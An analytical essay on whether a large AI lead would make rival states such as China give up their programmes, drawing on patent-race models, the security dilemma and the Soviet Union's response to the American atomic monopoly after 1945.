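# Does a leading power's lead in AI make rivals give up their own programmes? The atomic bomb as a test case

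## What would it mean for a rival to give up, and why compare AI with the atomic bomb?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The United States also leads in artificial intelligence (AI), but by less, and competitors are already developing the technology. Strategists disagree about how such a lead affects the states behind it, above all China. This is partly because "lead" can mean a number of months, what a technology can do, or a stock of inputs such as specialised chips, and people switch between these meanings.

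Some people argue that a large enough lead makes rivals stop competing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of the AI company OpenAI, argues this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He says the United States should offer its adversaries a deal once it is clearly going to win the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and that they will accept because "they'll know they won't win". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described a similar bargain, in which a coalition of democracies isolates its adversaries until giving up the contest is their best option. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against the idea, quotes Amodei's passage.

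The other camp expects rivals to speed up. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and urge the United States to avoid "provoking a race that all humanity could lose".

These positions are more compatible than they seem. Aschenbrenner expects American advances to make the Chinese leadership take AI more seriously at first, and expects it to concede only later, when the outcome is clear. If China speeds up its programme in 2026, that does not refute his prediction, but a rival that carries on after seeing it is hopelessly behind would count against it. The years after 1945 are worth studying because they put rivals in a similar position, when one state had atomic bombs and the rest had none.

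### How the bomb became the usual comparison

The comparison is older than the current rivalry, but two American documents gave it official standing. The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended first that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the bomb. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. It asked for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX" rating for the AI supply chain. DX is the top priority rating in American defence procurement and moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

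A year later, on 24 November 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order's contents were more modest. It directed the Department of Energy to build a computing platform for scientific research, using federal datasets and the national laboratories, and to have a first version working on at least one research challenge within 270 days. The work depended on funding from Congress, and Scientific American pointed out that the order set no defined budget.

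The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the mission's first year. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, around 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had committed another $2.5 billion in resources such as computing time and access to models. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office at the department, and the mission's director said that lack of money was limiting its impact. The Genesis Mission is far from the crash programme for AGI that the Commission wanted. A crash programme is a state project with top priority and whatever resources it needs to reach its goal as fast as possible.

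Scholars also compare AI with the bomb. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. The comparison appeals because both technologies have peaceful and military uses, both could harm whole societies, and the contest for leadership in AI reminds people of the Cold War. Critics object that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is a general-purpose technology. Hatz replies that even a poor match can teach something, for instance which policies will not carry over.

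### What each technology takes to build

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, a design and a means of delivery. The material is the hard part. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and separating it from the rest is very laborious because the isotopes are chemically identical. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts isotope separation at about 60% of the Manhattan Project budget. The alternative is plutonium, which is made in a reactor from the common isotope, uranium-238, and can then be extracted chemically at much lower cost. But a plutonium bomb is much harder to design. A uranium bomb can work like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another, while the plutonium bomb required implosion, in which explosives crush a core inward with great precision. For delivery, the United States used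 heavy bombers in 1945; missiles came later.

Ord adds another requirement, major political commitment, which matters a good deal to the question of giving up. For three years, a badly run committee with few resources oversaw the American work. After the government committed itself, spending rose from $15 million over those three years to $1.8 billion over the next three, and at its peak the project employed a thousandth of the American population. Of the five powers that attempted the bomb during the war (the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan), only the United States made a commitment on that scale.

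Five states had tested a bomb by the end of 1964:

| State | First test | Site | Time after the first American test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | New Mexico | – |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | Kazakhstan | 4 years, 1 month |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | Monte Bello Islands, Australia | 7 years, 2 months |
| France | 13 February 1960 | Algerian Sahara | 14 years, 7 months |
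| China | 16 October 1964 | Lop Nur, Xinjiang | 19 years, 3 months |

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one takes compute (computing power, chiefly from specialised chips), training data, people who know how to run very large training jobs, and algorithms (the methods that turn the other ingredients into ability). A large share of the most advanced chips comes from Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues say that the approach that has dominated the field for at least a decade steadily improves performance by using ever more data and compute. Aschenbrenner attributes at least half of the progress to algorithms, and he thinks the essential recipe for a model could be explained in an hour's telephone call. If he is right, some of what is needed to build a frontier model is far easier to transfer than enriched uranium.

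Private companies make these models. In late 2026 the strongest come from American firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi trail them. So the AI lead that a foreign government sees is mostly held by companies, and no single event shows that it has begun, as a first test does for a bomb.

### What a state that is behind can do

"Giving up" can mean several things. Strictly, it means abandonment, or ending a programme that was under way, so it excludes states that never had one. The table lists abandonment alongside the other choices open to a state that has fallen behind, with the evidence that would point to each.

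| Response | What the state does | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | Ends a programme under way | A closure decree; years without a budget; staff in other jobs; half-built plants left idle |
| Delay | Keeps the goal and moves the date | Later test dates; budgets that shrink and then recover; laboratories still open |
| Settle for less | Aims at a weaker version | A cancelled flagship project beside continued spending on smaller ones |
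| Compete elsewhere | Seeks an advantage in another field | Money moving to, say, missiles or conventional forces, or in AI to robots and applications |
| Catch up | Pursues the same capability, faster | Decrees granting top priority; rising budgets; earlier test dates |
| Steal | Takes designs, materials or secrets from the leader | Spy trials; defectors' accounts; close copies of the leader's design |
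| Sabotage | Damages the leader's programme | Intrusions traced to the state; attack plans; destroyed equipment |
| Bargain | Offers restraint in return for something | Negotiating records; a treaty; inspectors on site |

States combine these responses. Aschenbrenner's forecast for China includes at least three: building power supply faster than the United States can, stealing algorithms, and possibly making a last military attempt at sabotage before any deal. Some conduct falls between two rows. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, passes on part of the second model's ability, and it is disputed whether that counts as theft or as ordinary catching up.

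A rival that has only delayed its programme can look as if it has given up. The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939, but by Ord's account the government moved it far down the list of priorities when Germany invaded in 1941. The pause had nothing to do with an American lead. The programme did not reach even a moderate level of support until 1943, when it had about 20 scientists and 30 other staff. An observer in 1942 could reasonably have concluded that the Soviet Union had given up.

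Aschenbrenner and Amodei predict a bargain, which counts as giving up only if the weaker side then closes its programme or accepts limits and keeps to them. A government can negotiate while its laboratories work at full speed, and may even negotiate to gain time for them.

Public statements are also weak evidence that a rival has given up. A state that is behind has good reason to hide its work, since disclosure invites attack or sabotage to stop it from gaining the capability. Budgets and secret decrees are better evidence, though they often take decades to become public. A test date is hard to fake, but it reflects decisions made years earlier. AI programmes are harder still to judge because companies do most of the work. A developer may cancel a large model because it is short of chips or customers, without any change in its government's policy.

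### What did the lead change?

If a rival speeds up its programme after the leader shows what it can do, that doesn't mean the leader's success caused the programme. A Soviet programme already existed before the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the bombings cannot have created it, though they may have changed its size and pace. That is a narrower claim than the one Mateusz makes in a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, that the Manhattan Project and the bombings "caused" the Soviet Union to develop its arsenal, and it needs separate evidence.

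The effect of a lead is the difference between what the rival did and what it would have done had nobody been ahead. Only the first can be observed, which is known as the counterfactual problem. Suppose a state tested its first bomb in 1949. If it would otherwise have tested in 1952, the leader's example brought the test forward by three years. If it would otherwise never have built a bomb, the lead caused it to build one. If it would otherwise have tested in 1947, the lead delayed it by two years. The test date is the same in all three cases, so knowing the date isn't enough to work out the lead's effect.

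The Soviet programme also sped up for other reasons. The war in Europe ended three months before Hiroshima, which freed Soviet people and industry for other work. Soviet forces also seized German uranium. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, estimated that this brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year (Ord reports the estimate). Anyone who simply compared the Soviet pace before and after August 1945 would attribute that gain to the bombings too.

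Historians can still narrow the question. Plans made before the demonstration show what a state already intended, and minutes of closed meetings are a better guide to motive than speeches. Historians can also compare states that faced the same lead in different circumstances, for example with and without a security guarantee (another state's promise to defend them). These methods can't establish what would have happened otherwise, but they can rule out some possibilities.

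The argument about AI has the same gap. Advocates of an American sprint commonly say, as Mateusz notes, that China would race whatever the United States did. Their critics say that China would not race to AGI unless the United States did so first. Mateusz also relays the journalist Garrison Lovely's complaint that the Commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government intended to develop AGI to gain a decisive advantage. China may still have that intention, but the Commission recommended a race without establishing that China was racing. If a Chinese programme began afterwards, it would be very hard to tell whether China was responding to the United States or would have raced anyway.

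### A lead, its demonstration and the leader's threats

A rival can respond only to a lead it knows about. The United States was well ahead before July 1945, but it kept its work on the bomb secret, and the Soviet leadership knew of it only through spies. Hiroshima made the American lead a demonstrated lead, meaning one that rivals have seen proved.

A demonstration also helps rivals by showing them that the technology is possible. In 1939 the prospect of a chain reaction was enough to start a German project, although no state had a meaningful lead. In March and April of that year, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his team published results in *Nature* indicating that a chain reaction in uranium was possible. German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April, and a secret project in the war office followed immediately. For some years afterwards, many scientists still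 doubted that anyone could separate uranium on the necessary scale. Hiroshima ended that doubt for every government at once, including those that might have found the size of the American lead discouraging.

A leader may also hint that it will use its advantage, or cut rivals off from supplies, and a rival may respond to that conduct more than to the technology. Their effects are hard to separate because the two tend to occur together. American restrictions on chip exports, for example, directly limit what Chinese developers can buy. If China then spends heavily on chip factories, the restrictions may explain the spending better than the quality of American models does.

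## In theory, when does a lead discourage a rival and when does it spur one on?

Economists have studied this question most closely in patent races, where companies compete to make an invention first and the winner gets the exclusive right to sell it. In many of their models, a company that falls far enough behind cuts or stops its research because more spending is unlikely to win the prize. This "discouragement effect" is the best theoretical support for the idea that a big enough American lead would make rivals stop, but it depends on assumptions that fit companies better than states.

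### Why a company that falls behind drops out

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, models two equally able companies, one of which starts research slightly earlier. Each pays a fixed cost for every month of research. Its chance of making the discovery in a given month rises only with its experience, the total time it has spent on the problem, so research loses money at first and becomes profitable later. The prize is big enough to repay one company's research but not both companies', and the loser gets nothing. Neither company can speed up, so the late starter can never have more experience than the early one.

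Under these assumptions the late starter quits immediately, however small the gap, even though discovery is partly luck and it would have had a real chance of winning. If both companies kept going, the leader would eventually have enough experience to expect a profit from continuing even against a rival, and from then on it wouldn't quit. The late starter, with less experience, would still expect a loss at that point, so it would leave. Both companies can foresee this, so the late starter quits at the outset rather than take early losses that it won't stay long enough to recover.

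The result changes if the follower can overtake. When the research has two stages, a lucky company can finish the first stage before a more experienced rival, and the hope of doing so may keep it in the race. Delays in information have a similar effect. Suppose each company can take zero, one or two steps per period, two steps cost more than twice as much as one, and each company learns of the other's progress only after a delay. A follower can then sprint, taking two steps in a period, and draw level before the leader reacts. Level companies both sprint once the end is near enough. A company one step behind sometimes sprints and sometimes quits. A company two steps behind always quits, and the leader then slows to one step per period. A more valuable patent makes level companies sprint for longer, but a company two steps behind still quits.

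Whether a competitor gives up depends on more than how far behind it is. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a thesis that includes joint work with Christopher Harris, analyses a race in which two players take turns moving towards a finishing line. Each player has a "safety zone", a set of positions from which it could profitably outdo any effort its rival could afford. When one player is in its safety zone, the other does nothing. The zone grows if the player wants the prize more, cares more about the future or turns money into progress more efficiently. A player closer to the line may therefore give up if its rival is keen enough. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, conclude that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. To predict which government a lead in AI should discourage, we would need to know how much each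 government wanted to win as well as the length of the lead.

Vickers also considers a player whose only aim is to stop the other from winning. This player has an advantage because it only has to stay close enough that it could finish first if its opponent tried to finish, and then neither of them moves. A government that fears a rival's monopoly more than it wants its own is in a similar position, which makes it harder to discourage. But in the model, this player still gives up once it is far enough behind, because finishing second would do it no good.

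### Why effort peaks when rivals are level

Real programmes seldom close overnight, and models in which luck plays a larger part produce a gradual decline in effort. In one of Vickers's models, which works like a tug of war, the first player to get a set number of stages ahead wins the prize. A player that works harder is likely to complete its next stage sooner, but its costs rise with the square of its effort.

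Each player's effort depends on how much completing one more stage would improve its prospects. A player far behind would still be unlikely to win after another stage, and a player far ahead will probably win anyway, so neither has much to gain from it. When the two are level, whoever completes the next stage first becomes the favourite, so both have a lot to gain. Solving the model gives the efforts below, scaled so that each player's effort is 100 when they are level.

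| Gap between players | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Combined effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 stage | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 2 stages | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 3 stages | 12.5 | 1.6 | 14.1 |

The follower never gives up entirely, though it hardly tries when it is three stages behind. The leader also eases off, but later.

Other models produce similar results. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) modelled a two-stage race and found that both companies step up their research if the follower catches up.

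Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, offer some evidence from 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and measured competition in each industry by profit margins. Patenting was highest at intermediate levels of competition and lower at either extreme.

Their explanation is that competition has opposite effects on level companies and laggards. Level companies that compete fiercely earn very little, so each has a strong reason to innovate and get ahead. A laggard already earns little, and under fierce competition it wouldn't earn much more by catching up, so it has less reason to try. In the simplest case of their model, where companies can't copy each other, going from full collusion to full competition raises the research effort of level companies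 by 41% and cuts a laggard's by 20%. The data are industry averages, so they don't show individual laggards giving up. But they fit the model's further predictions that technology gaps would be wider in more competitive industries and that patenting would respond more strongly to competition where companies were technologically closer.

In that model, laggards are discouraged because catching up brings little reward. For example, two companies with the same product may start a price war. A state that catches up with an armed rival, however, may be able to deter it from attacking, which may be all it wanted.

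### The security dilemma

When one state arms for its own safety, its neighbours can't be sure the weapons are only for defence. They feel less safe and may arm in response, which leaves the first state less safe too. This security dilemma gives a trailing state a reason to keep going that a company in a patent race doesn't have.

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out two opposing accounts of how rivals react to strength in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the deterrence model, the rival takes whatever it can get. It sees concessions as weakness, and a show of strength restrains it. Nazi Germany in the 1930s is the standard example. In the spiral model, the rival mainly wants to be safe. It takes the same show of strength as preparation for an attack and arms itself. The first state knows that its intentions are peaceful, so it regards this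 reaction as proof of hostility and arms further. People often describe Europe before 1914 this way.

Each model fits some rivals, but a government has to choose its policy before it knows which kind it faces. An opportunist's weapons programme may look the same as a frightened state's. Dissuasion, the policy of staying so far ahead that rivals don't try to compete, is more likely to work against an opportunist than against a frightened state.

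Deterrence can also succeed without ending a weapons programme. A rival may decide not to attack but still keep building weapons, and a frightened rival may well want them as a deterrent of its own.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and serve only as an illustration. A state is behind and has to decide whether to continue its programme. W is the value of coming first, S the value of coming second, and N the value of having nothing while its rival has the technology. Continuing costs a further c and gives the state a chance s of succeeding at all. If it succeeds, p is the chance that it gets there before its rival. The state continues if

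s[p(W − N) + (1 − p)(S − N)] > c

The formula compares W and S with N because the state gets N if it stops, or if it tries and fails. The difference S − N is the value of coming second, which is how much better off a state is if it acquires a capability after a rival than if it never acquires it.

Suppose W = 50, S = −10, N = −100, p = 0.1 and c = 30. The state wants to come first, mildly dislikes coming second and dreads having nothing. The part in square brackets is 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 90 = 96, so the state continues if s is greater than 30/96, or about 0.31. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

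| Case | Value in brackets | State continues if s exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 96 | 0.31 |
| No chance of coming first (p = 0) | 90 | 0.33 |
| Second place worth no more than nothing (S = −100) | 15 | It stops |
| A more threatening lead (N = −200) | 196 | 0.15 |
| A less frightening rival (N = −30) | 26 | It stops |

Losing its last hope of coming first hardly changes this state's decision, because it was mostly competing for second place. But if second place is worthless, it stops even if its programme is certain to succeed. Second place is worthless in the patent races of Fudenberg and colleagues, where losers get nothing. It would also be worthless if, as some forecast, the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all rivals. A state that stops building for this reason may turn to sabotage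 instead of accepting defeat.

When the lead looks more threatening, the state needs only about half as high a chance of success to continue. The leader can have the opposite effect by making second place less necessary, for instance with a security guarantee or a credible promise of restraint. That raises N, enough in the last row of the table to make the state stop.

The formula can represent both kinds of rival that Jervis described. The state in the example is the frightened kind. An opportunist might have W = 200, S = 0 and N = −10, with the same cost of 30, because it wants to win but doesn't much mind having nothing. If both states have an even chance of coming first, the frightened one continues if s exceeds 0.25 and the opportunist if s exceeds 0.27. If the leader pulls ahead and p falls to 0.1, the opportunist stops, but the frightened state's threshold rises only to 0.31 because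 it still has most of its reason to compete.

A leader may change several of these values at once. Cutting off a rival's supplies, for example, lowers s or raises c, which discourages the rival, but it may also look hostile and so lower N. The cost c includes only what the state still has to spend, so a nearly finished programme is harder to stop than a new one, however far behind the leader it is.

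### What a rival knows about its position

Because governments usually keep military research secret, a state often has to guess how far ahead or behind it is. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. Neither state can drop out. Each chooses how much speed to give up for safety, and a winner that neglected safety may cause a disaster that harms both.

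In the model, the better performer is more likely to win, and "decisiveness" determines how much a small advantage matters. A one-unit advantage in performance gives a 73% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and more than 99% if it is 5. Low values suit a technology that nobody quite knows how to build, where luck may favour the weaker side, while high values suit an improvement on something that already exists.

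Learning how capable a rival is can make the race safer or more dangerous. States that discover they are far apart compete less and take more care, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is safer when both states' capabilities are public than when each knows only its own, unless decisiveness is high.

Ignorance can also keep a race going after one side has effectively lost. The United States worked on the bomb fearing a German one and not knowing how little progress Germany had made. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about the German danger, as saying in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail. A follower can make the opposite mistake and carry on because it doesn't know how far behind it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite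 Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019) for the possibility that a competitor will concede when it finds out.

That seems to favour showing a rival how far behind it is, but a demonstration such as Hiroshima can also keep the rival's programme going, because it proves that the technology works. In the worked example, a state stops if it puts its chance of success at 0.3. It continues if its rival's test raises that estimate to 0.4, even if the same test convinces it that it can't come first.

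In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) add the option of waiting. In their model, states learn more about a technology over time. They can use a powerful version early, which risks a disaster for both sides, or wait until they understand it better. The trailing state's behaviour depends on how far behind it is and on enmity, meaning how bad it thinks the leader's victory would be.

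They compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are far behind accept that they can't win, and runners who are level have little reason to risk cheating. Those a little further back may cheat because they can't win any other way. They suggest that Britain would be unlikely to take such risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might. A large lead could therefore make a very hostile rival reckless if that rival still has some chance of winning.

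By contrast, in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states cut the most corners when they know they are close. One likely reason for the difference is that Stafford and colleagues allow states to wait and learn. Level states can wait because either may still win safely later, while a state that is behind may lose its chance by waiting. In both models, a rival far enough behind becomes less dangerous. Applying that to the United States and China would require knowing how far behind is far enough, in months or in chips, and how much each fears the other.

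### Should states race less when they are level?

In the contest models, evenly matched rivals race hardest. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, doubt that China has caught up with the United States, but argue that even if it has, both countries should prefer cooperation to a race. They were writing after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1, and many Americans had concluded that the United States must race harder.

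In one thought experiment, the winner of a ten-mile footrace gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent at the beginning, has good reason to run. If both start at the beginning, each faces a serious risk of death, so both are better off cancelling the race if they can agree to. In the same way, two evenly matched powers that fear domination more than they desire it should prefer to stop racing and develop AI together.

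Goldstein and Salib's argument and the contest models can both be right, because they address different questions. The patent-race models don't let players cancel the race, so they describe what rivals do if it goes ahead, while Goldstein and Salib ask whether the rivals would be better off without it. The patent-race models even help to explain why a halt would be valuable.

In the version from Fudenberg and colleagues where companies can move one or two steps at a time, companies race hardest when they are level, which is also when racing wastes the most. As another invented example, suppose the patent is worth 100, a single step costs 8, a double step costs 20, and both companies have four steps to go. Both take double steps, so each spends 40 for an even chance of winning 100 and expects to gain 10. If they instead tossed a coin and the winner went on alone in single steps, the winner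 would spend 32, and each company would expect to gain 34 before the toss.

But in the same model, a company that gets one step ahead of a level rival gains at least half the value of the patent, or 50 in this example. Each side is therefore strongly tempted to break an agreement to stop, even though the agreement is very valuable to both. Goldstein and Salib recognise that each country would worry about the other racing in secret. They propose a jointly run laboratory that stays at the frontier, and mutual transparency about the best models. They point to New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons and inspected each other's, but acknowledge that inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Without reliable checks, a halt isn't really an option, and the contest models are the better guide.

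The two sides disagree more directly about the value of small gains. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI may have "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the last. An AI that is 5% better might bring a 5% advantage in a war, and one that is 10% better a 20% advantage. If so, the first steps away from parity are worth the least, and level rivals have the least reason to invest. In the tug of war, winning the next stage is worth a great deal to level rivals because the winner becomes the favourite.

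Momentum alone isn't enough to support Goldstein and Salib's argument. If every step makes the next more valuable, a government that plans ahead will also value the first step for the later ones it makes possible. Their argument works better if a rival can easily match each small gain, so that neither side expects to keep its lead. If a small lead tends to last and grow, evenly matched rivals have good reason to compete for it.

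A joint halt requires both sides to fear losing, which is most likely when they are close. In the footrace, the runner nine and a half miles behind would gladly cancel, but the leader has little reason to agree. Aschenbrenner expects a deal to come later, once the United States is clearly going to win. By then the weaker side has more reason to accept, but the leader has less reason to offer terms that would make the weaker side feel safe coming second or dropping out.

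## How did the Soviet Union respond to Hiroshima and Nagasaki?

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin made a small research project the top priority of the Soviet state, and four years later its scientists tested a bomb. The American lead didn't make him give up, and the timing suggests that seeing the bomb used made him hurry. But Hiroshima alone doesn't explain the Soviet effort, because he already had a bomb programme, spies inside the American one and little trust in his wartime allies.

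### The programme before Hiroshima

Soviet physicists took an interest in the bomb without American prompting. According to the historian David Holloway in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated in 1941 that an explosive chain reaction would need a critical mass of only 10 kilograms, but the German invasion kept them from publishing. That autumn a Soviet agent in London passed on the findings of the MAUD committee, a group of British scientists who had concluded that a bomb was feasible. Nobody in Moscow acted on them. German armies were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and its foreign intelligence, suspected a trap.

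The State Defence Committee, the small wartime cabinet that Stalin chaired, authorised work on 28 September 1942. It asked the Academy of Sciences to resume research on uranium and to report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible, according to the order quoted in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). It had not yet decided to build one. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, started with 20 kilograms of uranium, a gram of radium, two lathes and 30,000 roubles. By January 1944 his laboratory had 100 people, including support staff, and that April the government gave it 4 million roubles for the year.

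Kurchatov learned far more from spies than he could have found out with those resources. According to Ord's chronology, Soviet intelligence discovered in March 1943 that a reactor could run on unenriched uranium and would produce plutonium, which could be used in a bomb. This meant a bomb could be made without isotope separation. Reports on implosion arrived in early 1945. The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the British project and then at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. In September 1944, after spending a month on 3,000 pages of new material, Kurchatov wrote to Beria that the foreign effort was unprecedented in the history of science. He complained that the Soviet situation "remains completely unsatisfactory".

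Beria took over supervision of the Soviet atomic project on 3 December 1944. Radchenko, in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, sees this as a sign that Stalin was determined not to let the United States get too far ahead. Holloway attributes it to Beria's habit of seeking more things to control. Holloway's explanation fits better with the next request to Stalin, in May 1945, when Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Holloway estimates that the whole project employed about 1,000 people, or perhaps fewer, at the start of that year, while the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 at its peak.

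The pace was slow partly because Beria doubted his own spies. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book of that name, quotes an intelligence officer who recalled that Beria thought the reports might be disinformation meant to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work with no future. A scholarly review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, however, cites archival documents showing that Beria directed the atomic espionage from the beginning of the war and first drew Stalin's attention to the British and American plans. The accounts may both be right, since an intelligence chief can collect reports eagerly and still distrust them. Nearly four years of good intelligence about the Western projects had not led to a crash programme.

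### From Potsdam to the decree of 20 August

Before the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Soviet agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on about 10 July and expected a yield of 5 kilotons. The test took place on 16 July, and the yield was at least four times what the agents had reported. On 24 July, President Harry Truman told Stalin at Potsdam that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Witnesses disagree about how Stalin replied. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped Truman would use it against Japan, the British foreign secretary heard only "thank you", and Stalin's interpreter said Stalin just nodded.

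Three members of the Soviet party, Georgy Zhukov, Vyacheslav Molotov and Andrei Gromyko, wrote in their memoirs that Stalin then spoke of speeding up the Soviet project. An account from the Nuclear Museum quotes him telling his advisers, "We've got to work on Kurchatov and hurry things up." If these recollections are accurate, Stalin had decided to speed up the project before Hiroshima. But the memoirs date from long afterwards, and the decree that reorganised the project came on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima.

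In *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), available in English translation from the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Stalin created a Special Committee to supervise all work on atomic energy, including "the development and production of an atomic bomb". Beria chaired it. Of its nine members, only Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa were physicists, and the others were political leaders and industrial managers. Stalin also set up the First Main Directorate, under the committee, to run the laboratories, mines and factories. Boris Vannikov gave up his post as minister of munitions to head the directorate.

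The decree gave these bodies unusual powers:

- The Special Committee decided how much money, labour and material the Directorate needed, and the state planners had to provide for it under the heading "Special Expenditures".
- The committee had ten days to recommend which existing institutes and factories should move to the Directorate.
- The Directorate did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities, and no outside body could interfere in its work or ask about it without special permission.
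- The committee could exploit uranium deposits abroad, including those in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia.
- Beria took charge of all foreign intelligence on uranium and atomic bombs.

Such powers suited a new industry that would have to take people and materials from every other industry, and a research laboratory would have had little use for them. The decree is good evidence of how much Stalin committed and when. It gives no reason for the change and doesn't mention Hiroshima or the United States, so any account of his motives has to rest on other sources.

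On 25 January 1946, Stalin told Kurchatov that small-scale work was a waste of time and that they should work "on a Russian scale", according to Kurchatov's *Notes on the discussion* (1946). Stalin said they shouldn't look for cheap methods or polish the result, because all great inventions, like the steam locomotive, had been crude at first. He also promised the scientists good living conditions, with country houses and cars for some. These were extravagant rewards in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

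### Labour and uranium

The table compares the project before and after the decree. The figures come from different years and don't all measure the same thing, but the difference in scale is much too large for that to explain it.

| | Before August 1945 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Well behind the war effort | "Problem Number One" in internal documents |
| People | About 1,000 or fewer in early 1945 | Up to 460,000 (CIA estimate, 1950); over 600,000 (official Russian figures, 1951) |
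| Money | 4 million roubles for the laboratory in 1944 | Whatever the Special Committee decided was needed |
| Uranium | 20 kg for the laboratory in 1943; about 100 tons of oxide found in Germany in 1945 | Nearly 50 tons in the first reactor in 1946, with large-scale mining under way |

The figure of 600,000 is for 1951, two years after the first test, when the project had expanded to make more bombs, and it includes everyone involved in any way. By Holloway's breakdown, about 200,000 people mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium. Many of the labourers were prisoners. A 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books quotes his finding that very few of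 the prisoners in the uranium mines went free, even after completing their sentences.

The Soviet Union had so many people mining and prospecting because uranium was scarce. The Manhattan Project had ore from the Belgian Congo, while the Soviet Union in August 1945 didn't know where its supply would come from. The United States and Britain tried to keep the Soviet Union short of uranium. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to pass to Soviet control. In December 1945, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed that the United States controlled some 90% of the world's uranium and thorium.

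The shortage didn't last. Soviet scientists had already found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and in 1946 prospectors located large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany. Prospectors also found ore in Central Asia. Groves had assumed that uranium was rare, but little had been found because few people had had a reason to look for it.

### How Stalin understood the bomb

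Stalin believed the United States dropped the bomb on Japan partly to intimidate him. According to Holloway's interview for American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, the bombing seemed unnecessary to Stalin because Japan was already close to defeat, and he took it as a warning to be more cooperative about the settlement in Europe.

The bomb also endangered what Stalin expected to gain in the Far East. At Yalta in February 1945, the Allies had promised him southern Sakhalin, the Kuril Islands and rights over railways and ports in Manchuria if he joined the war against Japan. If Japan surrendered first, he might get none of them. After Hiroshima, he brought the Soviet attack, planned for 10 August, forward by 48 hours.

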